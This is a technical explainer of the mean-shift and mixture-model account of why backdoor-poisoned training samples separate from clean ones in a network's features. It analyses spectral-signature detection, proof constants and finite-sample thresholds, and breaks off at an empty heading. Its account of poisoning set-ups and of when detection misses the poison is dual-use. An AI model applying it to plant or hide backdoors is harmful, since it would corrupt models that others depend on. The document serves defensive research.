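# Why inputs carrying a backdoor trigger separate in a network's features: the mean-shift and mixture-model explanation

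## Poisoned and clean samples as two groups in feature space

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that makes the network output an attacker's chosen label whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data, which contain the trigger and are labeled with the chosen label. The network then learns the rule through ordinary training. It still behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so test accuracy gives little sign of the tampering. The network's internal activations are often more revealing, because those of poisoned examples tend to lie apart from those of clean examples with the same label. Several methods for finding poisoned data depend on this gap. A common explanation for it is that the trigger shifts the activations in a roughly constant direction, so the class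 with the chosen label contains two groups with different means.

### The poisoning set-up

CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs used to test image classifiers, has ten classes with 5,000 training images in each. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake planes for birds. The attacker copies 500 plane images, sets the same pixel to the same colour in each copy, labels the copies "bird" and adds them to the training set. The pixel is the trigger, bird is the target class, plane is the source class, and the 500 copies are the poisoned samples. The label "bird" now covers 5,500 images, of which 5,000 are clean.

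Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, ran attacks of this kind. In one, with bird as the target class and 500 poisoned training images, the network classified 89.8% of triggered test images as birds (the attack success rate). A network trained only on clean data did so for 1.2% of them. Accuracy on ordinary test images was nearly the same, at 92.3% for the poisoned network and 92.7% for the clean one. With 250 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 74.2%.

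The attacker in this example controls the labels, which Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call a corrupted-label attack in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. They contrast it with a clean-label attack, in which the legitimate trainer assigns the labels and the attacker can alter only the images. The type of attack determines which class the poisoned images originally come from.

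### Features, covariance, singular vectors and k-means

A network processes an image in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list that a late hidden layer produces for an image x is the image's feature vector, written h(x). In the CIFAR-10 network that *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) examines, this vector has 4,096 entries, so each image is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and the 5,500 images labelled "bird" form a cloud of points.

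The mean of the cloud is its centre, the average taken entry by entry. The covariance is a square table, Σ, that describes the cloud's spread. It holds the variance of each feature (the average squared distance from that feature's mean) and, for each pair of features, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. The variance along any direction u of length one is uᵀΣu. For example, if two features have variances 4 and 1 and do not vary together, the variance is 4 along the first axis, 1 along the second and 2.5 along the diagonal between them.

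The top singular vector is the direction in which this variance is greatest, which is the first axis in the small example. To compute it, one subtracts the mean from every feature vector, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, and applies the singular value decomposition. This yields perpendicular directions ordered by how much the rows vary along them. The first is also the top eigenvector of the covariance, and the literature uses both names. Such directions can reveal groups in unlabeled data. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) describe a well-known example from genetics in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. When researchers plotted the genetic data of Europeans along the top two singular vectors, people from the same country clustered together and the plot resembled a map of Europe.

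k-means looks for groups directly. The user picks a number k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. With k = 2 it splits a class in two whether or not the class has two real groups, so the split alone is no evidence of poisoning.

### The two-component mixture

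Let D be the distribution of the features of clean target-class images, W the distribution of the features of poisoned samples, and ε the poison fraction, the share of samples bearing the target label that are poisoned. The features of everything with that label then follow a two-component mixture:

F = (1 − ε)D + εW

A sample from F comes from W with probability ε and from D otherwise. In the running example, ε is 500/5,500, or about 0.091.

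The rest of this report examines the explanation that a trigger adds roughly the same vector to the features of every input that carries it. The samples with the target label would then form a mixture of two groups, clean and poisoned, with different means. A method sensitive to differences in means could separate them if the gap between the means is large enough, given the spread within each group and the fraction of samples that are poisoned.

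The formula can describe any class that contains some odd samples, and D and W need not be bell-shaped. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) uses the same expression for a general model of corrupted data in which the second distribution is arbitrary and unknown. The backdoor explanation adds the claim that samples from W gather around their own mean, at some distance from the mean of D.

The textbook model assumes that the clean distribution exists before anyone corrupts the data. Here, the network that computes the features was trained on the poisoned samples, so the features of the 5,000 clean bird images depend on the 500 stamped plane images. Adding more poison therefore changes ε and may also change D and W.

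### Trigger displacement and mean shift

Two different quantities could be described as the trigger's effect on the features, and one can be large without the other being large.

The trigger displacement is defined for a single input, as the feature vector of the stamped image minus that of the same image without the stamp. Recent work often calls it the trigger-activated change, as *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) does. Measuring it requires the trigger and both versions of the image, which a defender with a suspect dataset does not normally have.

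The mean shift, Δ, is the mean feature vector of the poisoned samples minus that of the clean target-class samples, Δ = μ_W − μ_D, and its length is δ. Tran and colleagues subtract in the other order, which reverses the sign of Δ but doesn't change δ. Methods that use a singular vector or a clustering algorithm work on the samples under one label, and Δ is the gap they can exploit there. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study that measures how well backdoors hide, treats trigger-activated change as a separate measure from the distance between group means. It computes that distance between the clean target-class mean and the mean of the poisoned samples from each source class, then compares it with the spread of the two groups.

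A short calculation connects them. Let μ_S be the mean features of the source images before the attacker stamps them, and let d̄ be their average trigger displacement. Stamping moves each image by its own displacement, so the poisoned mean is μ_W = μ_S + d̄. Subtracting μ_D from both sides gives

Δ = (μ_S − μ_D) + d̄

The mean shift equals the source-class mean μ_S minus the target-class mean, plus the average displacement. This is exact when μ_S averages over the same images the attacker stamped, and very nearly exact when the attacker picked those images at random from a large class.

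Suppose a network has two features and predicts "bird" whenever the first is positive. Clean birds have mean (4, 0) and clean planes have mean (−4, 0). The pixel moves planes by (7, 3) on average, a displacement of length √58, or about 7.6. Stamped planes therefore have mean (3, 3), and the network classifies a typical one as a bird. The mean shift between stamped planes and clean birds is (3, 3) − (4, 0) = (−1, 3), with length √10, or about 3.2. The identity gives the same result by adding the displacement to the difference between the clean means, (−4, 0) − (4, 0) + (7, 3) = (−1, 3).

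A trigger that instead moves planes by (8, 0) puts their mean exactly on the bird mean. The displacement is longer than before and the backdoor works better, but the mean shift is zero. If the trigger moves planes by only (5, 0), their mean is (1, 0), still on the bird side, and the shift is (−3, 0), with length 3. Of these two triggers, the one with the shorter displacement leaves the larger gap. A backdoor needs a displacement that carries the features across the decision boundary, but whether the poisoned samples then separate from the clean ones depends on where they end up.

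The same sum appears in a theoretical model. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) studies two classes with means μ and −μ. The attacker takes samples from the second class, adds a trigger αv (a unit direction v times a strength α) and flips their labels. The classifier takes these vectors directly as input, so the trigger displaces each sample by exactly αv. The mean shift is therefore αv − 2μ. If v is at right angles to μ, then δ² = α² + 4‖μ‖², and a stronger trigger always widens the gap. If v points the same way as μ, then δ = |α − 2‖μ‖|, and the gap shrinks to zero as α rises to 2‖μ‖, then grows again.

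How much each term contributes in a real network has to be measured, and the early papers emphasized different terms. Tran and colleagues stressed the displacement, reasoning that training should amplify the trigger in the features because the trigger alone is a strong clue to the label. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues stressed the source class in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, poisoned it with stamped 4s, 5s and 6s, and plotted the last hidden layer in three dimensions. The poisoned samples lay close to the clean 4s, 5s and 6s, which suggests that the displacement had not erased the difference between the classes. However, a three-dimensional plot of one network is not enough to determine the length of either term.

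*Information Blackhole* (2026), which studies networks that reconstruct three-dimensional shapes, assumes that the internal representation of a triggered input consists of a code for the attacker's target plus a remainder that depends on the source class. In a classifier, that remainder would correspond to Δ, which is whatever the displacement does not cancel.

Clean-label attacks nearly remove the first term, since the poisoned images already come from the target class. The attacks that Hayase and colleagues tested remove it only partly. In these attacks, the attacker first distorts the target-class images to make them hard for the network to classify without the trigger, and this distortion can move their mean before the attacker adds the trigger.

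The identity concerns only the means. The stamped planes move by roughly the same vector, and any variation in that movement affects the poisoned group's spread. If every stamped plane moves by exactly the same vector, the poisoned group has the same shape as the plane group but a different location. If the displacement differs from image to image, the poisoned group can be wider or narrower than the plane group, or split into pieces, even if Δ is unchanged.

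### Three ways of counting poison

Papers report the amount of poisoned data in three ways, so the same attack can be a "10%" attack in one paper and "1%" in another.

These papers measure the amount of poisoning in three ways. Chen and colleagues count poisoned samples as a share of all samples with the target label. This share is the ε of the mixture, and Guo and colleagues call it the class poisoning ratio. Hayase and colleagues divide the number of poisoned samples by the number of clean samples in the target class. Tran and colleagues do the same in their experiments, although the ε in their theory is a mixture weight. The third measure is the share of poisoned samples in the whole training set, which Guo and colleagues call the poisoning ratio. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, uses this measure with values from 0.1% to 10%.

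For m poisoned images added to CIFAR-10, the figures are as follows.

| Convention | Formula | 250 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the target label (ε) | m / (5,000 + m) | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Ratio to clean target-class images | m / 5,000 | 5% | 10% |
| Share of the whole training set | m / (50,000 + m) | 0.50% | 0.99% |

If the attacker relabels existing images instead of adding copies, the training set stays at 50,000 images and the percentages in the last row become exactly 0.5% and 1%.

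The first two conventions differ little when few samples are poisoned. A ratio r corresponds to ε = r/(1 + r), so 10% becomes 9.1%. Confusing either with the third causes a much larger error, which grows with the number of classes. Wu and colleagues use rates from 0.1% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, 10% is 5,000 images. If all of them come from other classes, they make up half of the target label and are no longer a minority there. The lowest rate, 0.1%, is 50 images, or about 1% of the label. From here on, ε means the poisoned share of the target label.

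### Where the idea came from

The mixture comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain accurate when some of the data is corrupted. Diakonikolas and colleagues trace the field to work by John Tukey in 1960 and Peter Huber in 1964. In Huber's model, the corruption only adds points, as the stamped copies do in the running example. In stronger models, an adversary can also inspect the data and delete good points.

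With many features, corrupted points can move the mean a long way even when none looks odd on its own. If each of 4,096 features has variance 1, an ordinary point lies about √4,096 = 64 from the mean, so distance alone does not reveal a corrupted point that is also 64 away. But if a fraction ε = 1/11 of all points lie 64 away in the same direction, together they move the mean by nearly 6. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a method. If a small fraction of corrupted points moves the mean a long way, many of them must lie far out in a particular direction, which the top eigenvector of a suitably adjusted covariance can find. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) addressed the same problem.

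Two papers from November 2018 applied the two-group model to backdoors. Tran and colleagues used robust statistics to analyze the features of each class. They gave the name "spectral signature" to the trace that poisoned samples leave in the covariance, and proved that the top singular vector separates the groups when their means are far enough apart relative to the variance and the poison fraction. Chen and colleagues described the groups similarly but did not prove a theorem. They reasoned that a network classifies a real bird as a bird for different reasons than it does a plane stamped with the trigger. They expected the activations to reflect this difference, so they split each class's activations with k-means.

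Researchers still build on the idea that poisoned and clean samples form two groups. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) splits each class around two centres to find poisoned samples, and its guarantee holds only if the centres are far enough apart. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) treats the separation as an assumption to check and applies the clustering method to speech models that perform several tasks at once.

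## How a difference in means turns the top singular vector

A defender who has the features of all 5,500 images labelled "bird" does not know which 500 are poisoned, so they cannot compute Δ directly. They can still compute the covariance of the whole class. If the clean and poisoned groups have different means, this covariance contains a term that depends on Δ. When that term is large enough, the top singular vector lies close to the direction of Δ.

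### The covariance of a mixture

Let Σ_D and Σ_W be the covariances of the clean and poisoned features, each taken around its own group's mean. The mean of the whole class is μ_F = (1 − ε)μ_D + εμ_W = μ_D + εΔ. The clean mean is therefore εδ from the class mean, and the poisoned mean is (1 − ε)δ from it on the other side.

A clean sample X deviates from the class mean by (X − μ_D) − εΔ. To get its contribution to the covariance, multiply this vector by its own transpose and average over clean samples. The cross terms vanish because X − μ_D averages to zero, which leaves Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ. Here ΔΔᵀ is the square table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of Δ times the j-th. The same steps for a poisoned sample, whose deviation is (X − μ_W) + (1 − ε)Δ, give Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting the two results by 1 − ε and ε gives ΔΔᵀ the coefficient (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)², which simplifies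 to ε(1 − ε). Hence

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

and the variance of the class along a unit direction u is

uᵀΣ_F u = (1 − ε)uᵀΣ_D u + εuᵀΣ_W u + ε(1 − ε)(u·Δ)²

The first two terms average the spread within each group and don't depend on the difference between the group means. Only the last term contains Δ, so a mean shift can affect the top singular vector only through this term. It adds nothing in directions perpendicular to Δ and adds the most, ε(1 − ε)δ², along Δ.

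In the running example ε is 1/11. If δ is 10, the clean mean lies 0.91 from the class mean and the poisoned mean lies 9.09 from it. The shift adds about 8.3 to the variance along Δ. Poisoned samples make up one eleventh of the class but contribute ten elevenths of this added variance. When ε is small, the added variance grows roughly in proportion to ε and with the square of δ, so an attacker who halves the poisoned fraction adds the same variance only if the shift grows by a factor of about √2.

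Robust statistics uses this identity to certify that an average is trustworthy. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, calculate that if a fraction ε of corrupted points moves the mean by m in some direction, those points add at least m²/ε to the variance in that direction. If no direction has unusually large variance, the corrupted points cannot have moved the mean far, and the statistician can ignore any that remain. Defending against backdoors is harder, because poisoned samples that barely move the class mean can still train the network to respond to the trigger.

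### The scoring rule

Tran and colleagues turned the identity into a procedure. They train a network on the suspect data and then, for each label, do the following:

1. Find the top singular vector, v, of the features of the samples with that label.
2. Give each sample the score ((h(x) − μ_F)·v)², the square of its projection on v.
3. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5ε of the class in all.

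They then retrain a fresh network on what remains. The user must supply ε, an upper bound on the amount of poison. In the running example, the rule removes 750 of the 5,500 "bird" images, at least 250 of which must be clean. The rule treats every label the same way, so a user who does not know the target class also loses about 14% of the images in each of the other nine classes.

The projection is squared because v and −v are equally valid singular vectors. Squaring still distinguishes the groups because most samples are clean, so the class mean lies much nearer to them. Yata and Aoshima (2015), in *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data*, calculated the limits of the projections when the distance between the means is much larger than the spread within each group. After division by their standard deviation, the projections of the clean and poisoned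 samples approach −√(ε/(1 − ε)) and √((1 − ε)/ε), respectively. For ε = 1/11 these are about −0.32 and 3.2, so a typical poisoned sample has 100 times the score of a typical clean one. At ε = 1/2 they are −1 and 1, so the squared scores do not distinguish the groups, however far apart the means are.

### A sufficient condition

Tran and colleagues call D and W ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t > 0 satisfies both of these conditions, where v is the top eigenvector of Σ_F:

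Pr[|(X − μ_F)·v| > t] < ε for X drawn from D

Pr[|(X − μ_F)·v| < t] < ε for X drawn from W

Less than a fraction ε of clean samples lie beyond the threshold, and less than a fraction ε of poisoned samples lie within it.

This definition is slightly weaker than the removal rule needs. In the running example, it allows up to 454 clean images beyond t. If all of them scored higher than the poisoned images, the 750 removed images would include only 296 of the 500 poisoned ones. Removing almost 2ε of the class would catch all the poisoned images even in this worst case. It could happen only if the clean features were arranged very unfavourably, but the definition alone does not rule it out.

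Lemma 3.1 of the same paper gives a condition for separability. Suppose that each group has variance at most σ² in every direction and that ε < 1/2. Then D and W are ε-spectrally separable if

δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The proof has to establish that v is close enough to Δ, and then that the groups lie far enough apart along v.

Start with v. No direction has more variance than v, so the variance along v is at least the variance along Δ, which is at least ε(1 − ε)δ². The variance along v is also at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·Δ)², because the within-group terms average to no more than σ². Putting the two bounds together and dividing by ε(1 − ε) gives

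(v·Δ)² ≥ δ² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε))

The assumption on δ means σ² is at most εδ²/6, so the subtracted term is at most δ²/(6(1 − ε)). Since ε is below 1/2, that is less than δ²/3. Therefore (v·Δ)² is at least (2/3)δ², which is at least 4σ²/ε. The gap between the two means along v, g = |v·Δ|, is then at least 2σ/√ε.

The rest uses Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with variance at most σ², the probability of being more than s from the mean is at most σ²/s². Setting s = σ/√ε makes this bound ε, so at most a fraction ε of clean samples lie more than σ/√ε from the clean mean along v.

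Now place the class mean at zero on the line along v and choose the sign of v so that the poisoned mean is on the positive side. The clean mean is at −εg and the poisoned mean is at (1 − ε)g. Set the threshold at t = εg + σ/√ε. A clean sample outside the interval from −t to t is more than σ/√ε from its own mean, which happens with probability at most ε. A poisoned sample inside the interval has strayed from its mean by at least

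(1 − ε)g − t = (1 − 2ε)g − σ/√ε

If the factor 1 − 2ε were 1, this distance would be at least 2σ/√ε − σ/√ε = σ/√ε, and Chebyshev's inequality would again give a bound of ε, which would complete the proof.

### Checking the constants

The published proof treats that factor as 1. The factor arises because the defender doesn't know the clean mean, so the rule measures distances from the mean of the whole class, which the poison has shifted towards its own mean. With the factor restored and g = 2σ/√ε, the distance is (1 − 4ε)σ/√ε, and the bound on the share of poison that the threshold misses becomes ε/(1 − 4ε)² for ε below 1/4. This is 1.1% at ε = 1%, close to the intended 1%, but it rises to 7.8% at ε = 5% and 28% at ε = 10%.

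Tran and colleagues also make a slip in the opposite direction, stating the squared gap along v as at least 2σ²/ε although their own calculation gives 4σ²/ε. The smaller figure would not complete the proof, because g would then be only about 1.4σ/√ε and the bound on missed poison would be nearly 6ε even without the lost factor.

Both problems are easy to repair. Rounding g² down to 4σ²/ε discards some of the gap, and keeping the exact expression shows that the argument goes through whenever

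δ² ≥ (σ²/ε) × [4/(1 − 2ε)² + 1/(1 − ε)]

At ε = 5% the bracket is 5.99, so the lemma's constant of 6 is just enough. With σ = 1, the lemma requires δ² = 120, which makes g at least 9.95 and t equal to 4.97. The poisoned mean is then at 9.45, and a poisoned sample must be more than 4.48 below it to fall under the threshold. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of this to just under 5%. At ε = 10% the bracket is 7.4, so the constant should be larger. Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary and did not try to optimize them. The correction does not change the dependence on σ and ε when little of the class is poisoned.

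The table gives the shift each version requires, in units of σ. For comparison, the last column gives the exact requirement when both groups are Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction.

| Poison fraction ε | Lemma 3.1, δ/σ = √(6/ε) | Corrected proof, δ/σ | Equal spherical Gaussians, δ/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 11.0 | 10.9 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 24.5 | 22.7 | 5.0 |

All of these figures assume that the defender knows the covariance exactly, and with a finite sample the requirement is higher.

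### Why the condition is sufficient but not necessary

The Gaussian column is much lower than the others and rises much more slowly as the poison becomes rarer. Part of the reason is that Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution with the given variance, including ones with very heavy tails. Under that inequality, up to 5% of samples can lie more than 4.5σ from the mean, whereas 5% of Gaussian samples lie more than 2.0σ from it. For 1% of samples, the distances are 10σ and 2.6σ.

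This caution is justified when only the variance of the clean features is known. Suppose that 5% of the clean bird photographs show birds in flight and that their features lie 4.5σ from those of the other birds. This subgroup adds a little less than σ² to the variance, so a class that otherwise varies very little still satisfies the lemma's assumption. But the subgroup would look just like a poisoned group with the same shift. Diakonikolas and Kane give a corresponding limit for estimating a mean. When only the covariance is bounded, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of σ√ε. At the lemma's threshold, the poison moves the class mean by εδ = √6 × σ√ε, which is of the same order. If the tails fall off as fast as a Gaussian's, the limit drops to the order of σε√(log(1/ε)), and much smaller shifts become detectable.

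The lemma also requires more than is needed to recover the direction of Δ when both groups have variance σ² in every direction. In that case, the class covariance is σ² times the identity plus ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ. The shift adds the most variance along Δ, so the top eigenvector is exactly Δ divided by its length for any δ above zero. The lemma's condition is stricter because it must also cover cases where the clean features already vary more in some other direction. In those cases, the rule can fail even though the groups hardly overlap.

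### When another direction varies more

Take features with two axes. Both groups have standard deviation 3 on axis 1 and 1 on axis 2, and the shift lies entirely on axis 2. The variance of the whole class is then 9 on axis 1 and 1 + ε(1 − ε)δ² on axis 2, and the two axes do not vary together. The top singular vector is therefore axis 2 only if

ε(1 − ε)δ² > 8

At ε = 5%, this requires δ to exceed 13.0. The corresponding figures are 9.4 at 10% and 28.4 at 1%.

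Now suppose δ is 6 at ε = 5%. The group means are then six standard deviations apart on axis 2. If the groups are Gaussian, a cut halfway between the means misclassifies about one sample in 740. But the shift has raised the variance on axis 2 only from 1 to 2.7, so the top singular vector is still axis 1, where the two groups have the same distribution. Removing the top 7.5% of scores therefore removes about 7.5% of the poison, the same share that removing samples at random would. The lemma does not show that the cut on axis 2 would have worked, because its σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction. Here σ is 3, so the lemma requires a shift of 33.

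The same comparison works in any number of dimensions when Δ lies along one of the natural axes of the within-group covariance (its eigenvectors). Let Σ̄ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W be that covariance, let s² be its variance along Δ, and let λ be its largest variance at right angles to Δ. The top singular vector points along Δ exactly when

ε(1 − ε)δ² > λ − s²

What matters is therefore the difference between two variances, and if s² is already at least as large as λ, any shift will do.

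When Δ is at an angle to these axes, the top vector turns gradually instead of switching from one axis to another. Its equation is Σ̄v + ε(1 − ε)(Δ·v)Δ = λ_F v, where λ_F is the largest variance of the whole class. Unless v is at right angles to Δ, rearranging shows that the component of v along each natural axis i is proportional to

Δ_i / (λ_F − λ_i)

where λ_i is the within-group variance on that axis. The denominator is smallest where the clean features vary most, so v leans from Δ towards those axes. As the shift grows, λ_F becomes much larger than every λ_i, the denominators become nearly equal, and v approaches the direction of Δ.

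In the two-axis case with ε = 5%, if δ is 10 and Δ makes an angle of 60° with axis 1, the formula places v only 18° from axis 1. The means are 7.4 apart along v, but the standard deviation there is nearly 2.9, so the gap is about 2.6 standard deviations. The best direction for separating these two groups would give a gap of 8.8 standard deviations.

Statisticians described this problem long before anyone studied backdoors. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved that the directions with the largest variance need not be the most informative about which of two normal groups a sample belongs to. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) repeats one of Chang's examples with 300 simulated points in 15 dimensions. Seeing the groups requires the first and last directions, because a plot of the top two doesn't show them. *Isotropic PCA and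 Affine-Invariant Clustering* (2008) treats an extreme version, two parallel "pancakes" that are wide in every direction except the one that separates them.

Yata and Aoshima analyzed gene-expression data from 44 leukemia samples, each with 12,582 measurements, from 24 patients with one subtype of the disease and 20 with another. The sign of the projection on the second singular vector separated the subtypes perfectly, while the first vector did not. They estimated the largest variance within the smaller group at 0.79 times the squared distance between the group means. Weighting this by the group's share of the samples gives 0.36 in the same units, which exceeds the 0.25 that the difference in means contributes, so the first vector followed the spread within that group.

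Hayase and colleagues found the same arrangement in the features of backdoored networks. They used an attack in which each half of the poisoned images has a different trigger pixel. With 250 poisoned images, the poisoned and clean samples were indistinguishable along the top two singular vectors, and the directions that did separate them had less variance. They report that the separating direction commonly has low variance in real data, so they whiten the features before looking for it.

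### Finding the direction and telling samples apart

The scoring rule works only if v has a substantial component along Δ and the groups overlap little along v. Whether v turns towards Δ depends on how ε(1 − ε)δ² compares with the differences in variance between directions. For a given v, the overlap depends on the gap between the means relative to the spread along v, and much less on the poison fraction.

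Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, prove a separate theorem for each requirement. They apply the algebra to input gradients, which record how the network's loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. In their model, a clean sample's gradient is pure noise with the same variance η in every direction, and a poisoned sample's gradient is similar noise plus a fixed signal p. The average of each gradient times its own transpose is then εppᵀ plus η times the identity, so p points along the top eigenvector whenever ε and the length of p are above zero. The coefficient is ε instead of ε(1 − ε) because they measure from the clean mean, which they set at zero. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the vector they recovered looked like the trigger and appeared in the same position in the image.

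In their theorem about sorting the samples, the bound on the number of errors is proportional to 1/‖p‖ + η/(ε‖p‖³), so a weak signal gives a poor guarantee even when its direction is exactly right. They interpret the bound by letting ‖p‖ grow without limit, but the theorem also scales every gradient to length one, so ‖p‖ cannot exceed one. It is safer to read the bound as a statement about signal strength relative to noise. Assuming equal noise in every direction also removes the difficulty of the two-axis case, but real features do not satisfy that assumption.

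*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that approximates each sample's features with a weighted average of the features of trusted clean images from the same class, and keeps the remainder r. It models the remainders in each class as a mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 in every direction, one centred at zero and the other at an unknown shift u. The logarithm of the ratio of the shifted density to the zero-centred one is u·r − ‖u‖²/2. This depends on r only through the projection u·r, so under this model, once u is known, the projection is all the detector needs from a sample to classify it. The trusted images also supply a clean baseline, so the detector can use the signed projection instead of its square.

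Without trusted images, a defender can score samples on several singular vectors in case the top one misses the shift. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) applies this to networks that summarize computer programs, where the trigger is a piece of code that never runs. The top vector alone did not always separate poisoned samples from clean ones. The revised score is the length of a sample's projection on the top k vectors, and with k = 1 it ranks samples as the original rule does. In the two-axis case with δ = 6, using both axes raises the average squared score of poisoned samples to about 42, compared with 10 for clean ones. However, about 3% of clean samples also have squared scores above 42 because of their spread on axis 1.

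The covariance identity suggests that a larger k should help most when poison is rare, since a smaller ε moves the shift further down the list of singular vectors. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested values of k from 1 to 50 on two code models, retraining each model after removing the highest-scoring samples. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate after retraining averaged 98% for k of 3 or less and 11% for k of 10 or more. With 5% poisoned the averages were 76% and 82%, and with 10% they were 90% and 92%. Le and colleagues conclude that a small k is better at the higher rates, but those differences are well within their confidence intervals. The result at 1% is much clearer and agrees with the identity, although they did not measure where Δ lay among the singular vectors.

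The high success rates at 5% and 10% may have more to do with how accurately the inputs must be ranked than with the direction of the top singular vector. Le and colleagues removed either 10% or 15% of the data in every test. That is at least ten times the amount of poison when 1% of the data is poisoned, so a rough ranking is enough, but at 10% the ranking has to be nearly perfect. Without any defence, every attack they tried succeeded on all triggered inputs with 1% of the data poisoned, so leaving a tenth of the poison in place at the 10% rate could preserve the backdoor.

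## What finite samples require and how whitening helps

The conditions so far assume that the defender knows the covariance of the class exactly. In practice, the defender estimates it from samples, which for a poisoned CIFAR-10 class might be 5,000 clean images and 250 poisoned ones. Random variation in such a sample produces directions of large variance even without poison, and the shift has to stand out from these as well.

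### How noise spreads the eigenvalues

Suppose a class contains no poison and its features have variance 1 in every direction. If the defender picks a direction in advance, the variance of 5,000 samples along it will usually be within about 4% of 1. But the top singular vector is picked using the samples, as the direction along which they vary most. There are so many directions in 4,096 dimensions that some will have a large sample variance by chance.

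The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the size of this effect. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. As the number of features d and the number of samples n grow with their ratio c = d/n fixed, the non-zero eigenvalues of the sample covariance fill the interval from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)². With 5,000 samples, this interval runs from 0.79 to 1.24 at d = 64 and from 0.009 to 3.63 at d = 4,096. In the larger case, the sample variance is about 400 times as large in some directions as in others, even though the true variance is equal in all of them.

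Both dimensions are relevant to the running example. The last block of the CIFAR-10 network has 64 filters, whose outputs at different positions in the image make up its 4,096 features. Averaging each filter's outputs over the positions would leave 64 features.

### The threshold for a visible shift

Write s for ε(1 − ε)δ², the variance that the mean shift adds along Δ. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the true variance along Δ is 1 + s. When s is large enough, the sample covariance has an eigenvalue near (1 + s)(1 + c/s), which is above the true value because the sample also contains noise. This expression is smallest at s = √c, where it equals (1 + √c)², the upper edge of the noise. If s is at or below √c, no eigenvalue separates from the noise. The shift is therefore visible only if

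ε(1 − ε)δ² > √(d/n)

If the noise variance is σ² instead of 1, the right-hand side becomes σ²√(d/n).

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved it for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions. Their paper, *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2008), was already circulating by 2004. They conjectured that the same critical value holds for real data, and remarked that the value came out of the computation without an intuitive reason. Baik and Silverstein proved the threshold for real and complex data, Gaussian or not, and for any ratio of dimensions to samples, in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (2004). A "spiked" covariance has eigenvalues that all equal 1 except for a fixed number, the spikes.

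*Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (Nadler, 2008) gives the version that fits a mixture most directly. It models each sample as a random number times a fixed vector, plus Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction. The random number needs only a finite fourth moment, so it can take one value for clean samples and another for poisoned samples. The model therefore includes two-component mixtures in which both groups have the same spherical Gaussian noise.

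The table gives the smallest visible δ for a class with 5,000 clean samples, in units of the noise's standard deviation.

| Poisoned samples | d = 64 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 250 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 9.6 |

A visible shift may still be too small to sort the samples accurately. If two Gaussian groups have means 1.6 standard deviations apart, a cutoff halfway between them misclassifies about a fifth of each group, even when Δ is known exactly.

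### How closely the sample direction follows the true one

Just above the threshold, the top singular vector v is still a poor guide to Δ. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, collect the proofs of the formula for the angle θ between them, which also holds for non-Gaussian data:

cos²θ → (1 − c/s²) / (1 + c/s) if s > √c, and 0 otherwise

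With 250 poisoned samples and d = 4,096, v is 61° from Δ when δ is 5, 46° when δ is 6 and 25° when δ is 10. At d = 64 and δ = 5, the angle is only 8°. The part of v that does not lie along Δ is spread over the noise directions.

This part also inflates the sample variance along v. At δ = 5 and d = 4,096, that variance is about 3.6, but fresh data from the same mixture would have a variance of only about 1.3 along v, so most of the apparent signal comes from fitting v to noise in the sample. Hayase and colleagues point out that theory therefore calls for splitting the samples in two and scoring each half with directions learned from the other, but they found no improvement when they tried it.

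These formulas all assume that d and n are infinite. Nadler shows that there is no sharp threshold at finite sizes, but v can still switch abruptly to a random direction, unrelated to Δ, when the largest noise eigenvalue exceeds the signal eigenvalue. The limiting eigenvalues are still accurate at moderate sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 2,000 samples of 1,000 variables built from random signs, with two true variances of 3 and 4. The theory predicts sample eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67, and the simulation gave 3.76 and 4.67. With 200 samples of 100 variables, it gave 3.62 and 4.71.

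### Where real features depart from the model

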